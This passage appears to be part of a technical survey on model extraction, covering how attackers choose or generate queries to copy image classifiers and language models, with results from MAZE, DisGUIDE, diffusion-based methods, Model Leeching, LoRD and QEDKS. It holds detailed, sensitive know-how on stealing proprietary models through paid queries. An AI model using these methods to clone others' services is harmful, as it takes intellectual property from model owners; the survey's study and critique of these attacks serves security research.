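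For the long movie reviews, 120 queries drawn at random gave 53.4% fidelity when they came from Wikipedia, 70.8% when they came from movie reviews in another data set, and 75.5% when they came from the target's own training reviews. Both sets of reviews did better than Wikipedia sentences chosen to be spread out, which gave 65.3%. A copier with access to a relevant pool therefore gains more from using it than from clustering a less relevant one.

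*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that classify the nodes of a network. Choosing queries by k-means on the nodes' embeddings gave higher accuracy and fidelity than random selection or another core-set method on every data set tested. On one data set, averaged over 100 runs, it also covered more classes than random selection at small budgets. At larger budgets, both methods covered every class.

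Diversity can also be one stage among several. *Marich* first shortlists the inputs with the highest entropy. It then runs k-means on them, representing each input by how its entropy would change if the input changed slightly, and keeps those nearest the centres. Finally, it queries the remaining candidates closest to earlier queries on which the substitute still disagrees with the target. With 1,070 queries to a news classifier, the substitute reached 87.01% accuracy, against 76.41% for the best of several rivals, which included k-centre, entropy and random selection. With 8,429 unrelated photographs and a CIFAR-10 target, it reached 56.11%, while the paper gives the best rival's score as 42.05% in one place and 40.66% in another. These experiments tested all three stages together, so they do not show what the clustering contributed.

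### Balancing the classes

Correia-Silva's group balanced classes after querying the target, by repeating images from rare classes. This corrects the training set but cannot recover the queries already used on common classes. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes a method that balances classes before querying, using the predictions of several substitutes. It generates more images than it needs, sorts them by predicted class, and takes an equal number from each class, starting with those on which the substitutes' predictions differ most.

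Suppose the copier wants 100 images, ten from each of ten classes, but the substitutes assign only four images to "frog". The method keeps those four and adds six of the remaining images, three with the highest disagreement and three chosen at random. The random choices are a useful safeguard because the substitutes may have misclassified some frogs.

Balancing queries across classes does not always give the best fidelity. If 95% of test inputs belong to one class, most disagreements between the copy and the original may fall in that class, but only a small share of a balanced query set comes from it. Balancing helps most when the copier would otherwise see too few examples of a class to learn it at all, as in the hate-speech experiment.

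### Measuring how diverse a set is

Several measures summarise how well a set of queries is spread out. The covering radius is the one that k-centre selection minimises. Mean pairwise distance averages the distances between all pairs of queries. Cluster occupancy divides the pool into groups and counts how many contain a query. The Vendi score estimates the number of effectively different items in a set of m queries:

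Vendi = exp(−Σⱼ λⱼ ln λⱼ)

where the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the queries' similarity table divided by m. Identical queries score 1, and m completely dissimilar queries score m.

The next table applies all four to the six-input pool. For the Vendi score, inputs have similarity 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The last row shows three queries from outside the pool, each unlike the others.

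| Queries | Covering radius | Mean pairwise distance | Groups reached | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 | 2 | 13.3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 |
| 0, 1, 20 | 9 | 13.3 | 2 of 3 | 1.9 |
| 100, 200, 300 | 100 | 133.3 | 0 of 3 | 3.0 |

Mean pairwise distance cannot distinguish the first set from the second, which misses the middle group. Neither mean pairwise distance nor the Vendi score uses the pool, so both rate the third set at least as highly as the first, even though the third set's queries are unrelated to the pool.

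Random noise images are diverse but irrelevant. Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 of them to their CIFAR-10 target, which labelled a large share "frog". The substitute trained on these labels agreed with the target on about 10.6% of test images, close to chance, compared with 81.57% when the queries were 100,000 photographs.

Covering radius and cluster occupancy do detect queries that lie far from the pool, but covering radius is sensitive to outliers. Adding a single input at 1,000 to the pool raises the first set's covering radius from 2 to 980. Occupancy depends on how finely the researcher divides the pool. If each input were its own group, the first set would reach three of six. Neither measure detects an irrelevant pool, so it is better to compute them on a sample of inputs like those the copy will have to handle.

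Even good coverage of the right inputs can miss a decision boundary. Suppose the target answers "no" to 0, 1, 2 and 10, and "yes" to 11 and 20. The queries 0, 10 and 20 have the best coverage in the table, but their answers show only that the boundary lies between 10 and 20. A substitute that puts it halfway, at 15, gets 11 wrong. An uncertainty rule would correct this error by querying 11, the unqueried input closest to 15.

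Choosing queries by uncertainty has the opposite weakness. Suppose instead that the target answers "yes" only to 10 and 11, and the copier has queried only 2 and 10. The substitute puts a boundary at 6 and answers "yes" to everything above it. It is wrong about 20 but most confident there, because 20 is farthest from the boundary, so an uncertainty rule would query 20 last.

### Small and large budgets

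Uncertainty scores are unreliable when few queries have been sent, but choosing queries for coverage requires only an embedding, which a copier can take from a pretrained model before sending any. As the number of queries grows, covering the pool wastes many of them on regions where all the neighbouring answers already agree.

As the query budget grows, a smaller share of evenly spread queries falls near the target's decision boundary. If a square is divided into equal cells with one query in each, a straight boundary across the square passes through about 10 of 100 cells (10%), but only about 100 of 10,000 (1%). In d dimensions, the share for n queries is roughly n^(−1/d), so with ten dimensions and 10,000 queries, the boundary still passes through about 40% of the cells. The case for switching to uncertainty sampling is therefore much weaker when the embedding has many dimensions that matter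 to the target.

The extraction results partly fit this account. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the filter and k-means led entropy by 22.6 points on hate speech and 5.6 on news topics, but when the budget tripled, these leads fell to 2.3 and 1.3. On long movie reviews, the lead fell only from 9.0 to 7.3. Coverage did not fall behind at larger budgets. Averaged over Pal and colleagues' eight tasks, k-centre led entropy by 1.1 points at 10,000 queries and by 0.7 at 30,000.

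Ordinary active learning, where people supply the labels, offers more support for coverage. Sener and Savarese tested k-centre selection on house numbers and two sets of small photographs, measuring the distance between images by their features in a network's last layers. K-centre selection beat random selection and every uncertainty rule they tried. Random selection also beat the uncertainty rules, including one that used the true labels to find the images on which the model had the highest loss. When they plotted 1,000 images chosen by that rule, large parts of the pool contained none. They blame the large batches, in which many of the chosen images resemble one another.

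Coverage did well in those experiments because the pool came from the same source as the test images, so every region of the pool mattered for the test. A copier with a pool of unrelated photographs would use many queries on regions that never appear in the test. Clustering did badly in the same experiments, although it worked for Dai and colleagues. Sener and Savarese started from a random labelled sample, which had probably already covered the dense regions where cluster centres lie. Dai and colleagues had no such sample and used clusters to choose all their queries.

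The selection method can also matter less than the target. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) compared methods at a budget of 5,000 queries on targets that classify indoor scenes. The copier generally achieved higher fidelity on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, than on ResNets, whichever method it used. The paper attributes this to the transformers' richer features, but the substitute was also a transformer, which may have made those targets easier to copy.

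## Generating queries when no data is available

A copier without a query pool has to make its own inputs. Random pixels are the simplest choice, and they can be enough on an easy task. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, used only random inputs to copy a classifier of house-number digits to over 84% accuracy. But when Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, tried random pixels on CIFAR-10, their copy was no more accurate than guessing, much like the earlier result of Pal and colleagues. Truong's and Kariyappa's groups both then trained a second network to produce better queries.

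### A contest between two networks

This second network is a generator, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). It starts with random weights, so its first images are noise. Because the copier has no real images, they train the generator to make images on which the target and the substitute give different outputs, since the substitute can still learn from those. The copier then trains the substitute on the target's outputs until the disagreement shrinks, and trains the generator to make new images on which the two differ.

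With f for the target, f̂ for the substitute and L for the difference between their answers, the objective is

min over f̂, max over G: E_z [ L( f(G(z)), f̂(G(z)) ) ]

E_z is the average over random choices of z. Training changes the generator's weights to raise this average and the substitute's weights to lower it.

Suppose the target outputs "yes" for numbers above 0.6 and the substitute does so for numbers above 0.4. They disagree only between 0.4 and 0.6, so the generator learns to produce numbers in that range. Training on the target's outputs might move the substitute's threshold to 0.55, and the generator must then produce numbers between 0.55 and 0.6. If the average disagreement reaches zero, the substitute matches the target on everything the generator can produce, but that may not include any realistic photographs.

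The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator competes with a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. A GAN's real images stay the same throughout training, but in an extraction the most useful images change whenever the substitute improves, and the substitute can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore stored the target's answers and kept retraining the substitute on them. This technique, called experience replay, uses no extra queries and improved accuracy by 7.3% on average.

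### What a hidden gradient costs

To improve the generator, the copier needs to know how the disagreement would change if each of the generator's weights changed slightly. Writing θ for those weights and x for the image, this gradient has two factors:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x × ∂x/∂θ

The copier owns the generator and can calculate ∂x/∂θ exactly. But ∂L/∂x depends on how the target responds to small changes in the image, and the copier can't see inside the target. Both groups estimated it by querying slightly altered images. For an image of d values, they picked a random direction u of length 1, moved the image a small distance ε along it, and calculated

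estimate = d × (L(x + εu) − L(x)) / ε × u

Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1), so the disagreement rises three times as fast with the first pixel as with the second.

| Direction u | Rise in L per unit of distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | (3.12, 4.16) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.8 | (2.88, −2.16) |
| Average of both | – | (3, 1) |

The estimate from each direction is poor, but combining two perpendicular directions gives the exact answer. A 32-by-32 colour image would need 3,072 such directions, which is too many for any copier to query for every image.

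With a single direction, the copier queries both x and x + εu, so a batch of 256 images costs 512 queries instead of 256. With m directions, each image costs m + 1 queries. If a round of training has n_G generator updates and n_S substitute updates, each on a batch of B images, its cost is

queries per round = B × (n_G(m + 1) + n_S)

Kariyappa and colleagues used ten directions, one generator update and five substitute updates per round, with batches of 128. Each round took 2,048 queries, 31% of which trained the substitute. Truong and colleagues used one direction and batches of 256. Each of their rounds took 1,792 queries, 71% of which trained the substitute.

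One random direction is enough, even though in 3,072 dimensions it is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. This works because the estimate always points at least slightly towards more disagreement. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, the substitute never got above 20%. With correct signs, it reached 85% after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten.

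The method also requires unusually precise inputs and outputs. Both groups used a step of 0.001, which changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.00002 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neighbouring levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.008 apart, so saving the altered image as 8-bit would erase nearly all of the change. A target that returns only labels would almost always give the original and altered images the same label, which would add nothing to the estimate.

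### Four methods from 2020 to 2023

The CIFAR-10 results of the four best-known methods are now outdated, but they show how researchers reduced the number of queries used for the generator. The main results for all four methods measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

In MAZE, Kariyappa and colleagues measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With 30 million queries, their substitute reached 89.85% accuracy, against 92.26% for the target. To test how much accuracy they lost by estimating gradients, they repeated the extraction with exact gradients taken from inside the target. At smaller query budgets, this improved accuracy by only 3.8% on average, so poor estimates were not the main obstacle.

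Truong and colleagues replaced the divergence with the sum of absolute differences between the two models' logits. The gradient of the divergence shrinks as the substitute approaches the target, which gives the generator little training signal. With 20 million queries, the change raised the substitute's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%, compared with 95.5% for the target.

Truong and colleagues had to recover the logits because the service returned probabilities. The logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits minus an unknown constant, which they removed by subtracting the mean. This turns both of Ba and Caruana's example logit vectors, (10, 20, 30) and (−10, 0, 10), into (−10, 0, 10), which is right only for the second. The method worked because the logits of the three networks they checked had a mean very close to zero. Without the correction, accuracy was 73.2%.

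Truong and colleagues also tried to reproduce MAZE and got only 45.6%. They worked from the published description because MAZE's developers had declined to share their code, and they used a different target and 20 million queries instead of 30 million. Either difference, or a detail missing from the description, could explain the lower figure. They also found their own method sensitive to its settings, and they acknowledge that their count of 20 million queries excludes those used to tune it.

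Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, used a target that returned only labels. Their method, DFMS-HL, trains the generator without any queries instead of searching for inputs on which the substitute and target disagree. A discriminator trains the generator to produce images that resemble a set of example images, and a second loss term rewards images that the substitute spreads evenly across the classes. With about 8 million queries, the substitute reached 84.51% when the examples were drawings of random triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles, and 92.06% when they were photographs from 40 classes unrelated to the target's.

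Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, returned to searching for disagreement, but without the extra queries it had required. They used two substitutes and trained the generator to make images on which the two disagree, so that the target's answer corrects at least one of them. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* describes a very similar method.

DisGUIDE reached 87.93% with 8 million hard-label queries and 94.02% with 20 million soft-label queries. With soft labels, it matched the 88.1% reported by Truong and colleagues after about 3.1 million queries. The defence paper *MisGUIDE* (2024) reports 87.5% and 94.2% for DisGUIDE against an undefended target, so these results seem easier to reproduce than MAZE's.

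| Method | Answers | Queries | Target accuracy | Substitute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE, Kariyappa and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| Data-Free Model Extraction, Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| DFMS-HL with drawings, Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | 8 million | 95.59% | 84.51% |
| DFMS-HL with photographs, Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | 8 million | 95.59% | 92.06% |
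| DisGUIDE, Rosenthal and colleagues | Labels | 8 million | 95.54% | 87.93% |
| DisGUIDE, Rosenthal and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 95.54% | 94.02% |

Twenty million queries is 400 per CIFAR-10 training image. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that they could cost up to $100,000. At Amazon's 2016 price they would cost $2,000, which is still expensive for a classifier of small images.

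### Pretrained image generators

Training the generator to make anything better than noise uses much of a large query budget. A copier can avoid this by using a pretrained image generator. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a written description.

In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion to make 200,000 images for each data set from prompts such as "a photo of a church", then shrank them to the size the target expected. They first trained the substitute on these images using the class names in the prompts as labels, which took no queries. Then they sent the target an equal number of images from each class and trained the substitute further on the labels it returned.

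Shi and colleagues report 81.58% accuracy with 5,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 target, compared with 12.57% for DisGUIDE. (Elsewhere the paper gives 81.51%, 81.8% and, in one passage, 87% for the same budget.) The comparison is accurate in a limited sense, but it is not a fair test of the two methods.

DisGUIDE trains in batches of 256, so 5,000 queries allow about 20 batches, while its published result used more than 31,000 batches. Shi and colleagues show that its images were still close to noise after 5,000 queries. They also gave the older methods 500,000 queries and report that their own method, still limited to 5,000, led by at least 20.8 points. But 500,000 queries is a sixteenth of the budget in DisGUIDE's published hard-label result.

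Comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same accuracy is more informative. Shi and colleagues reached 87.86% with 200,000 queries, almost exactly what Rosenthal and colleagues reached with 8 million. The targets were separate models of the same design, with accuracies of 93.92% and 95.54%, so the fortyfold difference is approximate, but it is large enough to suggest that a method with a pretrained generator needs far fewer queries.

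The 81.58% is also a poor measure of copying, because the substitute had already reached 80.6% before the first query. The 5,000 answers from the target added about one percentage point. Given the two models' accuracies, the substitute must have agreed with the target on at least 74.5% of test images before learning anything from it. Most of its ability came from the class names and from Stable Diffusion, which had learned from real photographs what cats and trucks look like. Without the first stage of training, the same 5,000 queries produced a substitute with 47.9% accuracy, which is a better measure of what the queries contributed and is still well above DisGUIDE's 12.57%.

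On one ten-class subset of ImageNet, Shi and colleagues trained a substitute to 73.64% accuracy with 30 queries. Thirty hard labels carry at most about 100 bits, so nearly all of that accuracy must have come from something other than the target's answers. Those answers seem to matter more when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the substitute scored 45.5% with no queries and 60.51% with 150,000.

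This approach works only if the copier can name the classes and the image generator can draw them. Truong and colleagues argue that the most valuable models are often those trained on data that is hard to collect. A public image generator may have been trained on few examples of such data, and a prompt naming a type of defect in one company's products might not produce useful images. Shi and colleagues tested only everyday categories, so their results don't show how much the method would help in copying a model trained on hard-to-collect data.

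### What counts as data-free

All these papers call their methods data-free, but they disagree about what the term excludes. Kariyappa and colleagues use it to mean that the copier has no data at all, and they classify a version of MAZE that uses 100 real training images as "partial-data". Rosenthal and colleagues call DisGUIDE "completely data-free" and contrast it with DFMS-HL, which needs example images.

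Sanyal and colleagues use "data-free" in two senses. Their comparison tables mark DFMS-HL as data-free even when its generator learns from photographs, and also mark Knockoff Nets as data-free, although it sends real photographs to the target. But the same tables have a separate "data-free" column for results with drawings only, and another table lists Knockoff Nets among the methods that use data.

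Shi and colleagues use the term "data-free" because the substitute trains only on synthetic images, and Oliynyk and colleagues use it the same way for their Stable Diffusion images. This meaning is the most common and the easiest to check. But real photographs can still influence the queries through the generator, so a reader who takes "data-free" literally will overestimate what someone can copy without real data.

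*CaBaGe* has the strictest definition. Its copier knows the input format and that the task is image classification, but not the number of classes, and has no real data even for testing the substitute. Few published methods fully meet the condition of having no real data. For example, Rosenthal and colleagues chose how often to replay stored answers by comparing accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images. A copier with no real images could not do this, and would also have trouble knowing whether the extraction had worked.

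### Where generated queries fail

A generator can leave out whole classes. Before Sanyal and colleagues added their class-diversity term, very few of their generated images fell into three of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The term averages the substitute's probabilities over a batch, giving αⱼ for class j, and adds

Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

to the generator's loss. The sum is lowest when all the αⱼ are equal. Including it raised the substitute's accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

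The term relies on the substitute's predictions, so a generator can appear to cover every class while the target assigns most of the images to a few. The term can also have the same value for a batch of varied images and a batch of ambiguous ones. With two classes, for example, predictions of (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do two predictions of (0.5, 0.5).

Missing classes are a bigger problem for a copier who doesn't know how many classes the target has. *CaBaGe* adds a class to its substitutes each time the target returns a new label, so if the generator never produces an image that the target labels "frog", the substitutes cannot output that label.

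Generators can also lose variety within a class. If one kind of image produces a lot of disagreement, the generator may make near-copies of it, a failure known as mode collapse. *CaBaGe* counters this with several generators that each supply an equal part of every batch, so that the others can compensate if one produces near-copies.

DisGUIDE's generator gets no reward for images on which its two substitutes agree, so if both are wrong in the same way, training does not push it towards the queries that would expose the mistake. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their method could get stuck this way, although this did not happen in their experiments.

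Finally, generated images may be too simple. Oliynyk and colleagues found theirs much easier to classify than photographs, and the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues suggest that simplicity lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. Using drawings instead of unrelated photographs lowered accuracy by about 8 points for CIFAR-10, and from 72.83% to 43.56% for CIFAR-100. Variety in the example images seems to have mattered more than whether they were real. On CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and of faces gave 84.83% and 85.82%, about the same as drawings, while photographs of 200 kinds of object gave 92.26%.

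Queries do not have to look realistic. DisGUIDE's images look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, yet its substitute came within two points of the target. But this took 20 million queries. Even a few real images can reduce the number needed. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave their generator 100 images from the target's training set, the number of queries needed to reach 90% of the target's accuracy fell from 30 million to 10 million on CIFAR-10, and from 30 million to 1.25 million on traffic signs.

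## Choosing prompts for language models

Someone copying a language model usually has plenty of inputs (prompts), because anyone can write a question and public data sets contain millions. Choosing which prompts to pay for is harder, and the methods developed for images only partly apply to text.

An image classifier accepts images of a fixed size, whereas a language model accepts text of almost any length. A vocabulary of 151,936 tokens allows roughly 10¹⁰⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A copier therefore has to decide which tasks the substitute should handle, then find prompts that exercise them. Embeddings are less reliable for choosing prompts than for choosing images. "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" and "Write a limerick about there being infinitely many primes" share a topic and several words but call for different abilities.

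Most prompts also have many acceptable answers. The usual training loss adds up how improbable each token yⱼ of the recorded answer is under the substitute, given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

Loss = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

If the target wrote "Canberra is the capital", this loss penalises a substitute that would have written "The capital is Canberra". On some tasks the wording hardly matters. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) had another model reword the target's answers as freely as it could without changing their meaning, then trained a substitute on the result. That substitute solved 69.4% of 500 competition mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained on the original wording.

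Because services bill by the token, a copier with a fixed sum of money must also choose between short answers to many prompts and long answers to a few. If a service charges $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, sending ten thousand 100-token prompts costs $1.50 with 10-token answers and $201 with 4,000-token answers.

### Ten thousand prompts or 625

A language model that samples its tokens can give different answers to the same prompt. With a budget of 10,000 answers, a researcher can collect one answer to each of 10,000 prompts or 16 answers to each of 625. Both options cost the same if the prompts and answers have the same average length, but the first covers more prompts, while the second shows more about how the answers to each prompt vary.

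| Probability | 10,000 prompts, one answer each | 625 prompts, 16 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a kind of task that makes up 0.1% of prompts | 0.005% | 54% |
| Seeing, for a given prompt, a method that the target uses in 10% of its answers | 10% | 81% |
| Getting at least one correct answer to a given problem that the target solves 20% of the time | 20% | 97% |

The first row favours more prompts and the other two favour more answers. Survey statisticians face a similar choice between visiting many households and interviewing several people in each. If the aim is to estimate an average over P prompts with m answers each, the variance of the estimate is

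σ_p²/P + σ_a²/(Pm)

where σ_p² measures how much prompts differ from one another and σ_a² how much answers to the same prompt differ. If both equal 1, the variance is 0.0002 for 10,000 prompts with one answer each and 0.0017 for 625 prompts with 16. More prompts always win this comparison when prompts are free. If finding a new prompt costs c_p and buying an answer costs c_a, the best number of answers per prompt is

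m = √(σ_a² c_p / (σ_p² c_a))

With equal variances, 16 answers per prompt is the best choice only if a new prompt costs 256 times as much as an answer. Training a substitute is more complicated than estimating an average, so the formula is only a rough guide. Repeating a prompt is more likely to make sense for a difficult, original mathematics problem, which may take an expert hours to write, than for an ordinary question, which is nearly free.

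Repeated answers to a prompt are also useful only if they differ. Both Jiang and Liu and colleagues set their target models to choose the most probable token every time, so repeating a prompt would normally have produced the same answer.

A copier might also buy several answers to the same prompt and keep the correct one, but this requires a way to recognise it, such as a known solution or a program that tests code. A majority vote works only when the right answer is the most common one, which is unlikely for a problem that the target usually gets wrong. The extra answers may also not be worth the money. When Jiang replaced 30% of the target's answers with deliberately wrong ones, the substitute kept at least 96.8% of its score on mathematics and on programming. But that substitute was already a capable model, and the errors might do more harm to one that had to learn the subject from the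 target's answers.

### Task sets, conversation logs and generated prompts

Existing task sets are the most convenient source of prompts because they are sorted by subject and many include correct answers that the copier can use for checking. Jiang drew 3,000 prompts from the harder levels of a collection of competition mathematics, and added 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended instructions. However, both the target and the substitute may already have been trained on well-known task sets, which makes it hard to tell from a high score on similar questions what the target's answers contributed.

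Logs of user conversations show what people ask language models. The pool used by Liu and colleagues includes prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million such conversations. Some logs also contain the answers, which a copier can train on without sending any queries. But a log reflects what its users wanted. If most of them wanted help with emails, a random sample will contain few difficult proofs, and a copier who wants a model that is good at mathematics will waste most of the query budget.

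A copier can also have a language model write the prompts. Wang, Kordi and colleagues made this approach popular with *Self-Instruct* (2022). They started with 175 tasks written by people. In each round they showed eight tasks to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had it write new ones, and discarded any whose wording overlapped too much with an existing task. This produced about 52,000 instructions. In 2023, Taori and colleagues at Stanford used a simplified version of the method to collect 52,000 instructions and answers from a later OpenAI model for less than $500. They trained LLaMA, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on this data and called the trained model Alpaca.

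Filtering by wording is a crude way to get variety. "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" and "What is the boiling point of acetone?" differ by one word, so the filter would discard the second, although their answers differ. It would keep both "Name three fruits high in vitamin C" and "Which foods supply plenty of ascorbic acid?", although their answers would be much the same. Generated prompts also tend to stay close to the seeds and to the kinds of question the generator often writes, much as an image generator can leave out whole classes. If the target model writes the prompts, the copier pays for those tokens as well as for the answers.

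### Broad and narrow imitation

Alpaca and similar models seemed to show that tens of thousands of prompts were enough to copy much of what a commercial model could do. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, first circulated in 2023, by training substitutes of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data from several sources.

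The substitutes picked up ChatGPT's style without its factual accuracy, and crowd workers missed the difference. The substitutes had become much better at following instructions, and the workers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But in later automatic tests of particular abilities, the substitutes had closed little or none of the gap between the model they started from and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well.

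Training on a broad mixture of answers could plausibly teach a substitute the target's style more readily than its facts. Suppose the target answers a thousand questions on a thousand subjects, each with a confident opening sentence followed by a tidy list. The tone and the list appear in every example, so the substitute has a thousand chances to learn them, while each fact appears perhaps once and helps little with the next question. Someone reading the substitute's answers can see the tone and the list immediately but would have to look up the facts.

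Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues also trained substitutes on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions modelled on Natural Questions, a test made from questions people had typed into Google. These substitutes came much closer to ChatGPT on that test, while the broad imitations either failed to improve or got worse. Zhao and colleagues call broad imitation general functionality extraction and narrow imitation targeted functionality extraction. The difference matters for choosing prompts because a query budget that is more than enough to copy one task can be far too small to copy everything a language model does.

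Gudibande and colleagues concluded that closing the general gap with ChatGPT would take either an unwieldy amount of imitation data or a better starting model, and that developers of open models should work on the starting model. Their evidence supports these conclusions for the models and answers of 2023. They could not test a dataset large enough to cover most of what ChatGPT could do, so their evidence does not show that broad imitation must fail.

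### More training from the same prompts

In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues aimed to copy ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo on a single task, answering questions about a passage of text. The questions came from SQuAD, a public set of passages and questions, and the substitute was RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, according to a summary also titled *Model Leeching* by Mindgard, the company where one of the researchers works. The method puts each question into a prompt template, sends it to the target, cleans up the reply and keeps only the answer for training.

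The substitute gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. Measured against SQuAD's own answers, it scored 75% for exact matches and 87% for F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The paper bases its claim to efficiency on the $50 price of the queries, but that figure depends on the task as much as on the method, because the answers were short and the questions already existed. SQuAD also comes with answers written by people, so someone who only wanted a model that could do SQuAD would not have needed ChatGPT. The experiment is better evidence that a small model can imitate a large one on a narrow task than that copying saves much labelling.

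Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, also drew their prompts at random from existing task sets, and they say that their method does not improve the queries. LoRD instead gets more training out of each answer. The copier buys one answer per prompt, and the substitute writes two drafts of its own. After giving the substitute some training on the target's answer, the copier checks which draft has become more probable.

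| Draft | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.022 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.015 | 1.5 |

Draft B is still the less probable of the two, but learning from the target's answer raised its probability more, so LoRD treats it as the better draft. The next step of training then lowers

−log(P(better) / P(worse)) − clip(log(P(target's answer) / P(worse)))

where "clip" limits the size of the second term to keep training stable. If the better draft doesn't pass certain thresholds, the target's answer takes its place. The substitute thus practises on several answers to each prompt while the copier pays for one. The extra drafts cost computing time instead of queries, and they cannot contain anything that the substitute was unable to write.

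Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the target and Llama3-8B as the substitute. They compared LoRD with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, using 16 prompts for each translation task and 64 for PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. The translation scores are BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words a translation shares with a reference translation.

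| Task | Substitute before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRD | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
| German to English | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.377 |
| Finnish to English | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| PIQA (accuracy) | 0.622 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.828 |

Most of the improvement came from a few random prompts and ordinary training. Sixteen translated sentences are too few to teach a model Finnish, so the substitute must have learned the language earlier and picked up mainly what kind of answer the task required. Another experiment suggests the same. Liang and colleagues trained seven substitutes of different sizes on two translation tasks. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, did worse translating from Russian than one with 1.3 billion did translating from German. The test sentences differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable,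 but the researchers conclude that a substitute needs some grounding in a language before the target's answers can help.

The paper's main efficiency claim is that LoRD needs about 87% fewer queries than ordinary fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues measured this on PIQA by starting with four random prompts and adding more until each method stopped improving. The saving is large, but it comes from one task where both methods needed few queries anyway. On summarisation, LoRD was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and substitutes with under a billion parameters sometimes did worse with it, perhaps because their drafts were too poor to learn from.

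Liang and colleagues also compare the number of queries theoretically. For prompts of N_Q tokens, answers of N_R tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, they estimate that ordinary training needs on the order of V^(N_Q) · V^(N_R) queries to cover the whole space of texts, while LoRD needs V^(N_Q) · C, where C is a constant. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and prompts of ten tokens, V^(N_Q) is about 10⁴⁷. The argument explains why drafts can replace repeated answers, but it doesn't provide a way to choose among the 10⁴⁷ prompts.

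### Prompts that grow out of earlier answers

QEDKS does choose its prompts. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, designed it to copy what a target knows about one field, such as medicine, without a list of questions to start from. It combines several of the ideas already used for images:

1. Ask the target a few open-ended questions and collect the names of specialist concepts from its answers.
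2. Write four questions about each concept, asking for its definition, its types, its function and the larger thing it belongs to.
3. Have the substitute answer the waiting questions, and send the target the one on which the substitute is least certain.
4. If the target's answer differs greatly from the substitute's, ask the target to explain the mistake.
5. If the target's answer moves between several topics, split it up and ask a follow-up question about each part.
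6. At regular intervals, cluster the recent answers and ask a question from the smallest cluster.

Most questions therefore come from the target's own answers. When Liu and colleagues implemented the method with a budget of 1,000 queries, they expanded three seed questions into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups. They disabled the third step, selection by uncertainty, so their version tests only the expansion.

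That step measures uncertainty by perplexity, which for an answer of n tokens is

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σⱼ ln pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability that the substitute gave to token j of its own answer. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though the substitute had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The measure has the same blind spot as entropy in image classifiers, since a confident mistake scores low. Free text adds another problem. A substitute may know exactly what anaphylaxis is and still hesitate between "begins suddenly" and "comes on quickly", which raises the perplexity although there is nothing to learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is only a proxy. The fourth step does detect confident mistakes, but only after the copier has paid for the answer.

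Li and colleagues gave three methods 500 queries each, with ChatGPT-4.1 as the target and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the substitute. For Model Leeching, they used ordinary questions from public medical and economics tests. For EvoKD, an earlier method that looks for the substitute's weaknesses, they used the same questions ordered by uncertainty. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three tests are medical or biochemical, and the last three are financial.

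| Test | Before training | Model Leeching | EvoKD | QEDKS | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 49.0 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 75.5 |
| PubMedQA | 55.3 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
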